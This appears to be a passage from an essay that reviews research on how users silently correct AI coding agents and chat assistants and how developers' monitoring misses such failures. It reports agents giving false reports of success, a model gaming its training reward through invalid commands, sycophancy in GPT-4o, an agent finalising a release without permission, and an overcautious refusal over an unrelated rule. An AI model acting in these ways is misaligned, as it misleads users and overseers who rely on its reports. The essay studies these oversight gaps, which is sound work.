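*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The programmers had installed a tool from the company Entire that saves each session with the code it produced. By September 2026 the collection held more than 229,000 user prompts.

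An AI model classified users' prompts by whether they contained *pushback*, meaning a visible correction, rejection or failure report. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

This does not mean that half of the agent's work was wrong, because pushback includes cases in which users supplied information they had left out, and one persistent mistake can provoke several objections. Baumann and colleagues also warn against accepting the AI model's labels uncritically. Still, the figure shows that these users routinely redirected the agent and that the logs recorded it.

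A log that doesn't record interruptions can hide an agent's failures. One user asked an agent to update a project's README, its introductory document, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. If the log had not recorded the interruption, the second prompt would have looked like any other request.

Baumann and colleagues also traced what happened to each line of code the agent wrote, using the sessions in the collection that they could match to a *commit*, a saved change to the project. They left out sessions in which people wrote all the committed code themselves. Of the agent's lines, 59.4% survived into a commit, people deleted 29.8%, and the agent itself overwrote about 8%. People rewrote the remaining lines, less than 3%, by hand.

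Some deletions could be hand edits, if a user removed the agent's lines and then typed in a better version. The researchers checked 100 deletions and found that in 92 of them the code did not reappear in any form. So these programmers seem to have thrown away code they disliked far more often than they repaired it. If the AI company learns of a deletion, it can tell that somebody did not want the code, but not why.

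The code that users keep is not necessarily good. In vibe coding, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, users kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the work. But an automatic security checker found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the shared ones. Vibe coders may have kept more because the agent worked better for them, or because they checked its code less closely.

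The same doubt applies to changes over time. The share of the agents' code that survived rose from 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April, to 59.4% in September. Better agents may explain much of the rise, but the number of projects also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed, so the two figures describe different groups of users.

### The sessions that nobody saved

Entire's tool publishes a session only when the user commits something, so the collection excludes sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent produced. The failures that annoyed users most may therefore be missing.

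Baumann and colleagues estimated how much abandoned sessions could inflate the average success score. An AI judge had rated the success of every session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If users abandoned a share *a* of all sessions and each of those deserved a zero, the true average would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*). That would be 65.9 if users abandoned 10% of sessions, 58.6 at 20% and 51.2 at 30%.

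Nobody knows what *a* is. Zero is also a harsh score, since some people who commit nothing still received a useful explanation. But the calculation shows that the average depends on which users stay. Suppose 90 sessions deserve a score of 75 and ten deserve 20, for an average of 69.5. If the users in the ten bad sessions start abandoning them, the recorded average rises to 75 although the agent is no better.

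The collection is also limited to public projects whose programmers chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. People who know that anyone can read their chats may complain more politely or less often.

### Mistakes that programmers fixed without comment

A second study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at what the objections were about. It examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from the April release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. The rest came from programmers who had published their chat histories with another tool, SpecStory.

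An AI model read each session and listed 29,896 possible breakdowns between programmer and agent. In a second pass, the model rejected those that the conversation did not support, such as cases where it had faulted the agent's behaviour but the programmer had not. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was the programmer's wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those an agent did something it had no permission to do. In one, the agent finalised a software release without asking.

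Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 of the episodes (9.3%). The others may well have been resolved too, because people tend to mention a failure and move on without confirming that the next attempt worked. Among the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.5%, the programmer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%.

Much of the 91.5% follows from how the researchers chose their cases, so it is weak evidence that agents hardly ever catch their own mistakes. The researchers counted a breakdown only if the programmer objected to it, which usually excluded cases where an agent ran a command, got an error message and fixed the command before anyone commented. The 5.5% is probably too low because it includes only programmers who said in the chat that they had taken over, and someone who fixes a line in the editor has no need to tell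 the agent.

Silent corrections are therefore absent from the study, and Tang and colleagues point out that this hides some kinds of failure more than others. Programmers are likely to complain when an agent ignores an explicit instruction or goes far beyond the task, but they may fix a small bug without mentioning it. In the study, 38.3% of episodes involved a broken instruction and 17.8% involved faulty code, though an episode could have more than one label. If programmers were a little more than twice as likely to object to a broken instruction as to faulty code, the two problems would be equally common.

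Ease of fixing cannot be the only explanation, though. Faulty code accounted for 22.9% of episodes in code editors and 8.5% of those in command-line sessions, even though a small bug is easiest to fix by hand in an editor. People in an editor may see more of the code and so notice more bugs, or they may use agents for different work.

Corrections in the chat also seem to leave many causes in place. When a session had at least one episode, the next session in the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had none. Faulty code in particular tended to recur from one session to the next. We would expect this if programmers, like the nurses, fixed each result but left the cause in place. But some projects are harder for an agent, and some programmers complain more than others, which would produce the same pattern.

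Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Agents improved a good deal in that time, which probably explains much of the decline. But programmers also gained experience, which may account for some of it, as with the crews in reliability tests.

### Unnoticed or quietly corrected

Outside programming, users seem to object much less. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations come from WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their chats.

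AI judges found some kind of failure in 62,557 of the conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12% the user visibly reacted, and in the remaining 9% the user reacted to one problem but let another pass. A company that looked only for complaints would have found a small minority of the failures.

The 79% needs some care because in 63% of all the conversations the user sent only one message, and so had no later chance to object. In longer conversations, Potts and Sudhof found that the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50%. The judging was also indirect, since three AI models listed features of each conversation, such as a factual error or a sign of frustration, and a final model decided from that list whether the conversation had failed. This made different judges agree more often, but none of them could ask users what they had wanted.

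The models in those chats are now very old, so Potts and Sudhof checked whether the pattern still holds by having four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. The great majority of the remaining failures still counted as invisible and were of much the same kinds as before.

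This comparison is weak evidence about how users behave today, because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object to them. It does suggest that newer models still make the kinds of mistake that people tend to miss, such as a confident false statement or a plausible answer to a slightly different question. We would need newer conversations to tell whether people still miss these mistakes as often.

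A more basic difficulty is that Potts and Sudhof call a failure "invisible" if the user either "did not catch" it or did not react to it, and those are different events. Suppose two people ask an assistant to draft an invitation, and it puts the wrong weekday next to the date. One sends the invitation as it is, and the guests are confused. The other notices the error and corrects it in a word processor before sending the invitation. Both conversations end after one reply, and Potts and Sudhof would count both as invisible failures.

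Only the second person compensated for the mistake. The first didn't notice it and passed the harm on. A feedback button might capture the mistake the second person corrected, but it wouldn't help someone who thinks the invitation is fine. That person needs a more accurate model or a warning to check the date.

The most common category in the study, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", has the same ambiguity. The user stops writing while the request still seems unresolved. They might have given up, tried another assistant, finished the job by hand, or found the answer good enough. The 79% is therefore not a compensation rate, because it combines corrections made elsewhere with mistakes that nobody corrected, and the conversations do not show the proportions.

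### Skilled users and visible failures

Users' skill seems to help expose an AI assistant's faults in conversation, whereas in most of the earlier cases, such as the submarine captains' secret depth settings, skill helped to hide the machine's faults.

In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof examined about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. They excluded two large groups of near-identical chats from most of the analysis. An AI model rated each user's skill with AI on a four-step scale. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, compared with 24% among the least skilled. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled.

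About 64 of every 100 conversations with the most skilled users would contain a failure, and 38 of those failures would be visible. For the least skilled users, about 24 would contain a failure, and only three of those would be visible. A company that counted complaints would find about 13 times as many among the most skilled users, although they had fewer than three times as many failures. The company would be badly misled if it concluded that the product worked best for the least skilled users, since about 21 of their 24 failures drew no reaction.

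The skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users' tasks. The skilled users' conversations also tended to be longer, which gave them more chances to object. Potts and Sudhof therefore fitted a statistical model that controlled for length, complexity and subject, and skill still predicted both more success and more visible failures.

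This may be because skilled users of an assistant make corrections through the assistant. Someone who wants a better paragraph from ChatGPT usually has to say what was wrong with the last one, so getting the work done also leaves a record of the problem.

However, part of the result comes from how the study measured skill. The AI model rated users by what they did in the conversation, treating refinement of an answer over several messages as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill. Pushing back therefore makes a user more likely to count as skilled and also makes the failure more likely to count as visible. An expert who copied a flawed answer into a document and corrected it there would look like a passive beginner. The study gives good evidence that some people correct an assistant openly and others do not, but weaker evidence about what experts do outside the chat.

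### Why people rephrase

Interviews can reveal some of what the logs miss. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people what they did when a conversation with an AI assistant went wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, used assistants mainly for simple questions.

Users often began by trying again. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one user said. Some broke the task into smaller pieces or added detail. If that failed, they restarted the conversation or tried another company's model, expecting that one of them would probably solve it. Under time pressure, they accepted a mediocre answer and fixed it themselves because that was faster than more prompting. Like the nurses' quick fixes, these responses got the work done, but most gave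 the assistant no information about what had been wrong.

Sharma and colleagues grouped the reasons into four barriers. The first is a loss of common ground. Assistants forgot the goal of a long conversation, and several people found that further corrections only made the assistants stray further. Starting over was sensible, but it threw away the corrections people had already made.

The second barrier is that answers are hard to check. One participant said that out of five research papers an assistant cited, one or two would be invented. Identifying the invented ones takes work, and when people were short of time they relied on a general impression or copied the answer without thinking about feedback. In some cases where a log seems to show that a user silently accepted a failure, the user may have suspected a problem but not had time to check.

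People also had trouble putting the problem into words. They could tell that a paragraph or chart was wrong but couldn't explain why, so they wrote something like "improve the flow". The fourth barrier is the amount of information a useful correction requires. Supplying the missing context can take longer than the task itself, so users sent a short hint and hoped it would be enough.

The less experienced participants often gave no feedback simply because they did not know they could. One said that ChatGPT had never asked for any. This fits the finding that the least skilled users' failures are mostly invisible, and it suggests that it would be easy to get some of these users to give feedback.

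We can't estimate how common each reason is from sixteen volunteers. As a rough measure of how often users give feedback at all, Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found it in fewer than 4%, far below the pushback on nearly half of prompts in SWE-chat. The two studies defined feedback differently, and one counted conversations while the other counted prompts. But programmers also have more reasons to object. Their sessions are longer, they can run the code to see whether it works, and they will probably have to fix any bug they ignore.

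Even good feedback in a chat usually goes to the assistant and not to the people who built it. A user who explains why an answer is wrong is more likely to get a right one, but the explanation reaches an engineer only if the company collects and reads it.

### Corrections that become standing instructions

Language models keep no memory between sessions by default, as *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) explains, so a programmer may have to repeat Monday's correction on Tuesday. Most coding agents can therefore read a file of standing instructions, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. A programmer who is tired of telling the agent not to use a certain command can put that instruction in the file once.

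According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Anthropic's documentation advises users to update the agent's instruction file when Claude repeats a mistake, or when they catch themselves retyping a correction from an earlier session. This is good advice for users, but it turns a repeated failure into a local rule, and users don't have to record in the file that a failure prompted the rule.

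Many standing instructions have nothing to do with defects in a model. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a rule that tells the agent to add an entry to a security list for every new program component of a certain kind. The rule began with a human reviewer's comment that such an entry was missing. No model could have known that company's list in advance, so the rule supplies local knowledge. An instruction not to claim that tests have passed without running them comes closer to correcting a defect.

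*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found rules about the agent's own behaviour in 79.3% of repositories, and rules about checking work before declaring it finished in 49.7%. Some programmers probably wrote these rules after a bad experience, while others probably copied them from a template or added them as a precaution.

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied why people change their instructions. In its survey of 99 programmers, 78% said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors, and nearly half said one way they built up a rule file was to add a rule only when the AI made a mistake. But when the researchers classified 511 changes in public projects, only 32 (6.3%) looked like corrections. Most of the others extended the rules to new parts of a project or supplied background.

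Cai and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes because they find them frustrating. That may be right, but the two figures are compatible, since one is a share of people and the other a share of changes. A programmer who makes one correction for every 15 other edits would fit both. Corrections are also hard to recognise afterwards, because a rule such as "use the newer library" could be either general policy or a response to an earlier mistake.

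Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions for coding agents through the history of 1,867 projects and found that only 0.9% recorded why somebody had added them. The average file more than tripled its number of instructions over its lifetime. Chakrabarti argues that people are afraid to delete a rule once they have forgotten its purpose, because the old problem might come back. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so when somebody rewrote most of the file at once.

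The rules have some effect. Cai and colleagues checked 160 changes and found that project files complied with a rule 49% of the time before the change and 72% afterwards. Programmers often edited the relevant code at the same time, so the agent following the rules cannot explain all of the improvement. Compliance then fell to about 65% within a few commits.

When users write a rule to prevent an agent's mistakes, the rule can mislead an AI company that counts objections, even if it works only half the time. Suppose an agent uses the wrong command in 10% of sessions, and users object every time. In 1,000 sessions the company sees 100 objections. Users then add a rule that prevents half of these mistakes, and the count falls to 50, although the agent itself has not changed. Suppose the next model is worse and would use the wrong command in 15% of sessions without the rule. If the rule still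 prevents half of the mistakes, the company sees 75 objections, so the agent appears better than it was at the start.

A rule can also hide an improvement. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded 118 failures during six weeks of work by AI agents on a personal collection of documents and scripts. The remedy was a written rule for 23 of them and a program, such as an automatic check, for 38. In the other 57 cases, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi only corrected the affected document or record.

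The researcher then recreated five of the failures on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the original remedy. The model declined one task because of an unrelated rule about deadlines. Three of the other four failures did not occur in any run, with or without the remedy. The remaining failure, out-of-date numbers in the documentation, came back in all three runs without its automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

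With three runs per condition, a mistake that still happens one time in ten would often not appear. Only one of the three failures that disappeared also cleanly tested a written rule. In that case, the agent had once quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed, but the new model read the latest entry first without being told to. A user who kept the rule could not have noticed that the model no longer needed it.

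Hassanzadeh Aliabadi was the user, the record-keeper and the researcher, and had a strict policy of recording every repeatable failure. Even so, the record omitted minor mistakes that the researcher corrected in the chat.

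## What AI developers' own monitoring can miss

Users correct AI systems to get their work done, and what the AI developer learns from a correction depends on what data it collects. Suppose a coding agent writes a program that exports a list of customers, then reports that the program works. The programmer opens the exported file and finds the last customer missing. The table shows what six common sources of feedback would contain if the programmer complained to the agent, and what they would contain if the programmer instead added the missing line of code without comment.

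| Source of feedback | After a complaint in the chat | After a repair by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Nothing, unless the programmer also clicks one | Nothing, unless the programmer clicks one |
| Usage figures | A longer session | A short session, with all the agent's code still in place |
| Trial of a new version | One more objection, if the company counts them | One more user who seems satisfied |
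| Test suite | Nothing, because no user takes part | Nothing |
| Automated reading of logs | An objection | A finished task |
| Incident reports | Nothing, unless the programmer files one | Nothing, unless the programmer files one |

Unless the programmer clicks a button or files a report, the right-hand column contains no sign of a failure, so combining the six sources would not reveal it.

### Ratings and usage figures

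Many AI assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each answer, but people seldom click them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant in the code editor that Google's programmers use. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a random sample of 372 regular users sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of its answers, or 0.6%. Rating an answer interrupts the user's work and, like a nurse's report about missing linen, mostly benefits somebody else.

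Nam and colleagues therefore tried to infer users' satisfaction from what they typed next. An AI model classified about 7% of the messages as negative and 1% as positive, which gave 13 times as many signals as the buttons. Another 75% were neutral, and the remaining 17% opened a conversation, so there was no earlier answer to react to. The method couldn't measure satisfaction in the third of conversations where the user sent only one message. The sample also left out people who had made ten or fewer requests, including anyone who tried the assistant a few times and gave up.

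Usage figures cover all users but are hard to interpret. In the Google data, conversations with a negative tone had about ten turns, compared with six for positive conversations and four for neutral ones. A company that took long conversations as a sign of interest would have ranked the most frustrating ones highest. Counting returning users is probably a better guide. Users whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following four weeks (correlation 0.15). But as Nam and colleagues point out, such figures arrive late and do not explain what went wrong. People may also keep using a tool they correct every day because the alternatives are worse or their employer has chosen it.

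### Looking for dissatisfaction in the logs

When Nam and colleagues checked some of the messages themselves, their judgement matched the AI model's in 75% of cases, and in 85% of the negative ones. But they too had only the text and could not ask the users how they had felt.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods for detecting dissatisfaction in ChatGPT conversations, using conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer, so a detector that flagged messages at random would be right in 17.8% of its flags. The best method reached about 33%, on a measure that averages this share over looser and stricter settings. The data set is small, and better detectors may be possible, but some messages give very little to go on. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for a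 short profile for a watch shop's Instagram page, replied only "SHORTER".

The two studies are compatible, because readers can agree about which messages sound annoyed and still miss many people who were dissatisfied but didn't show it in their messages.

Other systems try to trace a complaint to its cause. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes one from Amazon that looks for corrections, rephrased requests and abandoned sessions. It then compares the user's correction with the agent's answer and works backwards through the agent's steps to find where the error began. On 60 invented conversations with known faults, it identified the right step 72.7% of the time, and 82% of its proposed fixes worked. But the method starts from the user's correction, so it can't trace an error when the user edits the file without telling the agent.

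Developers may be unable to find the cause of a failure even when a user clearly complains about it. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of the breakdowns that programmers objected to, including about half of those involving faulty code. The logged conversations showed that the code had failed, but the reason often lay in project files or program behaviour that the logs did not include.

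### Tests and trial releases

AI developers can also test a model before any user sees it. Tests are quick and give every version the same tasks, but nobody has to use what the model produces. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the test suites for 38% of a set of real software tasks. When METR reviewed some of the code by hand, it found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged. Newer models are much better, so the size of this gap is out of date. But whenever code passes its tests and is still not good enough to accept, a programmer would have to do the remaining work, which the test score does not measure.

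In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, after running automatic tests and a trial release. In the trial, a small share of users received the new version, and the company compared their reactions with other users'. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it rewarded in training. The automatic tests generally looked good, and people in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for *sycophancy*, an excessive eagerness to please, and it released the update based on the test and trial results.

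OpenAI finished releasing the new version of its model on Friday 25 April. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI believes that user ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Workarounds probably had little to do with it. People rarely correct an answer that pleases them, so this fault was closer to one that goes unnoticed than one that users notice and fix. Users who saw through the flattery could ignore it or ask for a harsher opinion without clicking thumbs-down.

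Ratings are rare, and the episode suggests they may also be biased towards agreeable answers, which collecting more of them would not fix. But the episode also supports the use of field data, since two days of wide use exposed what the tests and the trial had missed.

### Complaints the company could not reproduce

AI developers also rely on users to report faults. In September 2025, Anthropic opened an investigation after reports that Claude's responses had become worse. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the case five days later. The following month, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) described how OpenAI's Codex team had investigated whether its coding agent was getting worse. The team found a mixture of changes in behaviour and smaller problems rather than one large fault, which shows that a wave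 of complaints does not always come from a single hidden defect.

A more detailed account comes from the spring of 2026, when users again complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Introduced | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | The agent seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
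| 26 March | A bug in clearing old reasoning | The agent became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to keep messages short | Somewhat worse code | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, so at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither employees' own use nor Anthropic's tests initially reproduced the problems. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set during the investigation.

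A bug in Claude Code got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by employees. Claude Code normally keeps its earlier reasoning so that it has a record of why it made each change. To save costs, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it again at every later turn, and the agent kept working with less and less of that record. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

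Users could have escaped this bug by restarting the program, which would have looked as ordinary in the log as the office's morning restart. Anthropic does not report how many people did this. It credits the discovery of the faults to users who sent reports from inside the program or posted reproducible examples online.

Useful reports take some effort. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one reply asks people to reproduce the problem in a new chat, copy the session's identifier, send feedback from the program, and then open a support request with the identifier and a summary. Another user had gone back to two older models for most work. The reporting procedure gives engineers what they need for many faults, but it would not have worked for one like Claude Code's forgetfulness, which began only after a session had been idle for an hour and so would have disappeared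 in a new chat.

### When the agent's own report is wrong

An agent's false report of its work is particularly likely to stay hidden because many users read the report instead of checking the work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, one per session, with the records of what the agents had done. Of these, 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more.

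They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One user reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. But the code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment, and the user restarted the program and saw the same errors. In another case, the agent's work passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", although it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place.

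An agent can make a false claim by mistake, so the 37% does not mean that agents deceive people in a third of sessions. Some of the false claims were small, such as a wrong count of files, and blatant or damaging ones seem to be far rarer. Yang and colleagues present the 37% as a description of their sample, not as a rate for all coding agents.

Many false claims probably go unchallenged. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 passages in which Tang and colleagues had found a programmer disputing an agent's account of its work. The earlier study covered 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, and some had several disputes, so programmers disputed a report in less than about 21% of sessions. In the later sample, checking only one report per session found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of sessions. The two studies used different methods, so this comparison is rough. It also cannot show whether the other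 programmers missed the false claim, thought it unimportant or repaired the work themselves.

Programmers have a reason to repair the code themselves instead of challenging the agent, because someone who can see the missing line may be able to type it faster. After a challenge, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages, and the agent's recorded working time had a median of 5.6 minutes.

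Even an open challenge can be hard to detect from its tone. In Yang and colleagues' data, users sounded dissatisfied in 139 of the 188 messages in which they first challenged a report. A detector that looked only for dissatisfaction would have missed the other 49.

### How training could reward a false report

If an AI developer trains its models on users' reactions, silent repairs could reinforce a fault as well as hide it. Suppose a user finds that an agent's report is false and fixes the work without comment. The log then contains a confident report and no complaint, so the session looks successful. If the developer rewards the model for sessions like this, it also rewards the false report.

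When users silently repair an agent's work, training could come to favour false reports of success. Suppose an agent fails to finish the job in 200 sessions. In 100 it admits this, and 30 users complain. In the other 100 it reports success, and 60 users discover the failure. If all 60 complain, training that penalises complaints will favour honest reports. But if 45 of the 60 repair the work by hand and only 15 complain, the same training will favour false reports, because they draw half as many complaints as honest ones.

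Yang and colleagues counted false reports, and interviews with users have shown that people sometimes fix an AI system's mistakes without telling it. Nobody seems to have measured how often people do this after a false report.

At least some companies train on users' reactions. OpenAI used ratings for GPT-4o, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a faster method. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor releases a version of its coding model, Composer, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model, and that it can release a new version every five hours. In a trial, this training made the agent's edits 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. Better work would explain both results, but a more convincing agent could also produce them.

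The closest evidence that a model can learn to exploit a gap in its feedback comes from Cursor. Its model, Composer, works by issuing commands, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid command, so they never counted against the model. Composer learned to issue an invalid command on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed both habits and changed the rewards.

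Jackson and colleagues argue that models have more trouble cheating real users than cheating a simulated test, because people who want working code will object to a trick, and each objection helps engineers improve the training. The argument is good where users do object. But Jackson and colleagues make it conditional on the reward capturing what users really want, and the reward may not do so when users repair a flaw without the company seeing it.

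The last step, from rewarded sessions to more false reports, remains a conjecture. Yang and colleagues say that training could reinforce false reports if an automatic judge credits claims of success without checking them. In one example they mention, a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge but did not make its simulations more accurate. The example makes the conjecture more plausible, but the reward came from a judge, not from users who had repaired the work.

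Changes over time give only weak support. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026. They suggest that training may reward working code and claims of completion more than honest reporting. However, breakdowns of all kinds became rarer per message, so a growing share does not necessarily mean more false reports. The mix of sessions also shifted toward the command line, where self-reporting problems were more common than in code editors (27% of episodes against 20%). Within each group, the share rose too little to rule out chance.

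After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers. OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to other modes. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if the company reuses the model's output as training data. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

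Mentions of goblins are harmless, and they are easy to count because anyone can search for the word. A company cannot find false reports by searching for a phrase like "all tests pass", because that statement is usually true.

### What a full transcript can reveal

AI developers have one great advantage over the Navy's torpedo designers, who had no accurate depth records from torpedoes fired in attacks. A coding agent's transcript contains the commands it ran, the results it received, and what it told the user. A company that keeps these transcripts can check an agent's report against its actions without waiting for anybody to complain.

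Yang and colleagues tested how well this works. They gave an AI model the agents' reports and the transcript leading up to each one, but not the users' later reactions. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those that human annotators had identified. With detailed guidance on what to compare, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. An AI developer could therefore detect many false reports even if every user repaired the damage without mentioning it. Transcripts can also contain evidence of agents skipping or weakening the checks on their own work.

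Yang and colleagues warn that the detector is less reliable as a reward, because it is imperfect and agents trained to satisfy it may learn to evade it. They tested it only on public software projects, and annotators' mistakes could affect the scores.

The volume of records is another obstacle. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot's traffic from June 2026, with 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to AI models, or about 59 calls per session. Users started relatively few of these calls. People could read only a tiny fraction of such records, so a company has to rely on automated tools and decide in advance what they should look for.

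A transcript is also incomplete evidence about the work itself. If an agent never ran the export program, its transcript can show that the claim of success had no basis, but it can't show that the last customer is missing from the export. In 56 of 395 disputed claims, Yang and colleagues could not determine what had gone wrong because the records did not show the relevant state of the work.

### Repairs outside the transcript

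Whether an AI developer can see a repair that a user makes by hand depends on what other products it supplies. Cursor can measure whether the agent's edits stay in the code because it also supplies the editor. A company that supplies only the model may receive no data after the agent's last message. Even Cursor's measure would miss the repair to the export program if the programmer only added a line, because all of the agent's lines would still be there.

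Privacy rules can deprive an AI developer of evidence. If a customer's contract requires the developer to delete conversations quickly, or forbids its staff and automated tools to read them, the developer cannot check them later for false reports. There are good reasons for such terms, since conversations can contain medical details or trade secrets. But the customers who insist on them may use AI differently from other customers. If hospitals and banks keep their transcripts private, an AI developer will learn more about its model's mistakes in public software projects than in medicine or finance.

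Users can also have one company's model repair another's work. In *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to correct errors made by GPT-5.5. Anthropic's log may then contain a request to fix code with no mention of which model wrote it, so neither company could work out everything that happened from its own records.

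Sometimes no person takes part in the repair. Many companies build AI models into automatic processes, in which one program checks the result and passes it to the next. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter on the Claude Code complaints who said that people working directly with the agent notice a drop in quality and can correct its course. In an automatic process, the commenter warned, the drop goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". By then, a later agent may have repaired the mistake or built on it.

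Automatic retries can make a worse model look like a more popular one. Suppose a deploying company's program sends each job to a model, checks the result, and retries up to twice if the check fails. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success, the program finishes 99.2% of its jobs. If an update lowers that chance to 60%, the program still finishes 93.6%. The deploying company sees a fairly small decline, while the AI developer sees the average number of requests per job rise from 1.24 to 1.56, an increase in use of about a quarter. The developer could discover the reason by looking for repeated requests, if it is allowed to keep them and someone thinks to investigate the increase.

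## Ways to make compensation visible

When a company tests a self-driving car on public roads, a test driver usually sits behind the wheel and corrects the car by taking over if something seems wrong. California has required companies to report these takeovers to the state since 2014. Since most safety rules require companies to count accidents, California's rule offers a rare test of what happens when a regulator has them count corrections.

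### Counting takeovers

The California Code of Regulations called a takeover a *disengagement*, meaning that the automated mode had switched off because of a detected failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a notice from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, reports that companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. It warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

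One reason is that companies could interpret the definition differently. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule did not define "immediate" or "safe operation". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary.

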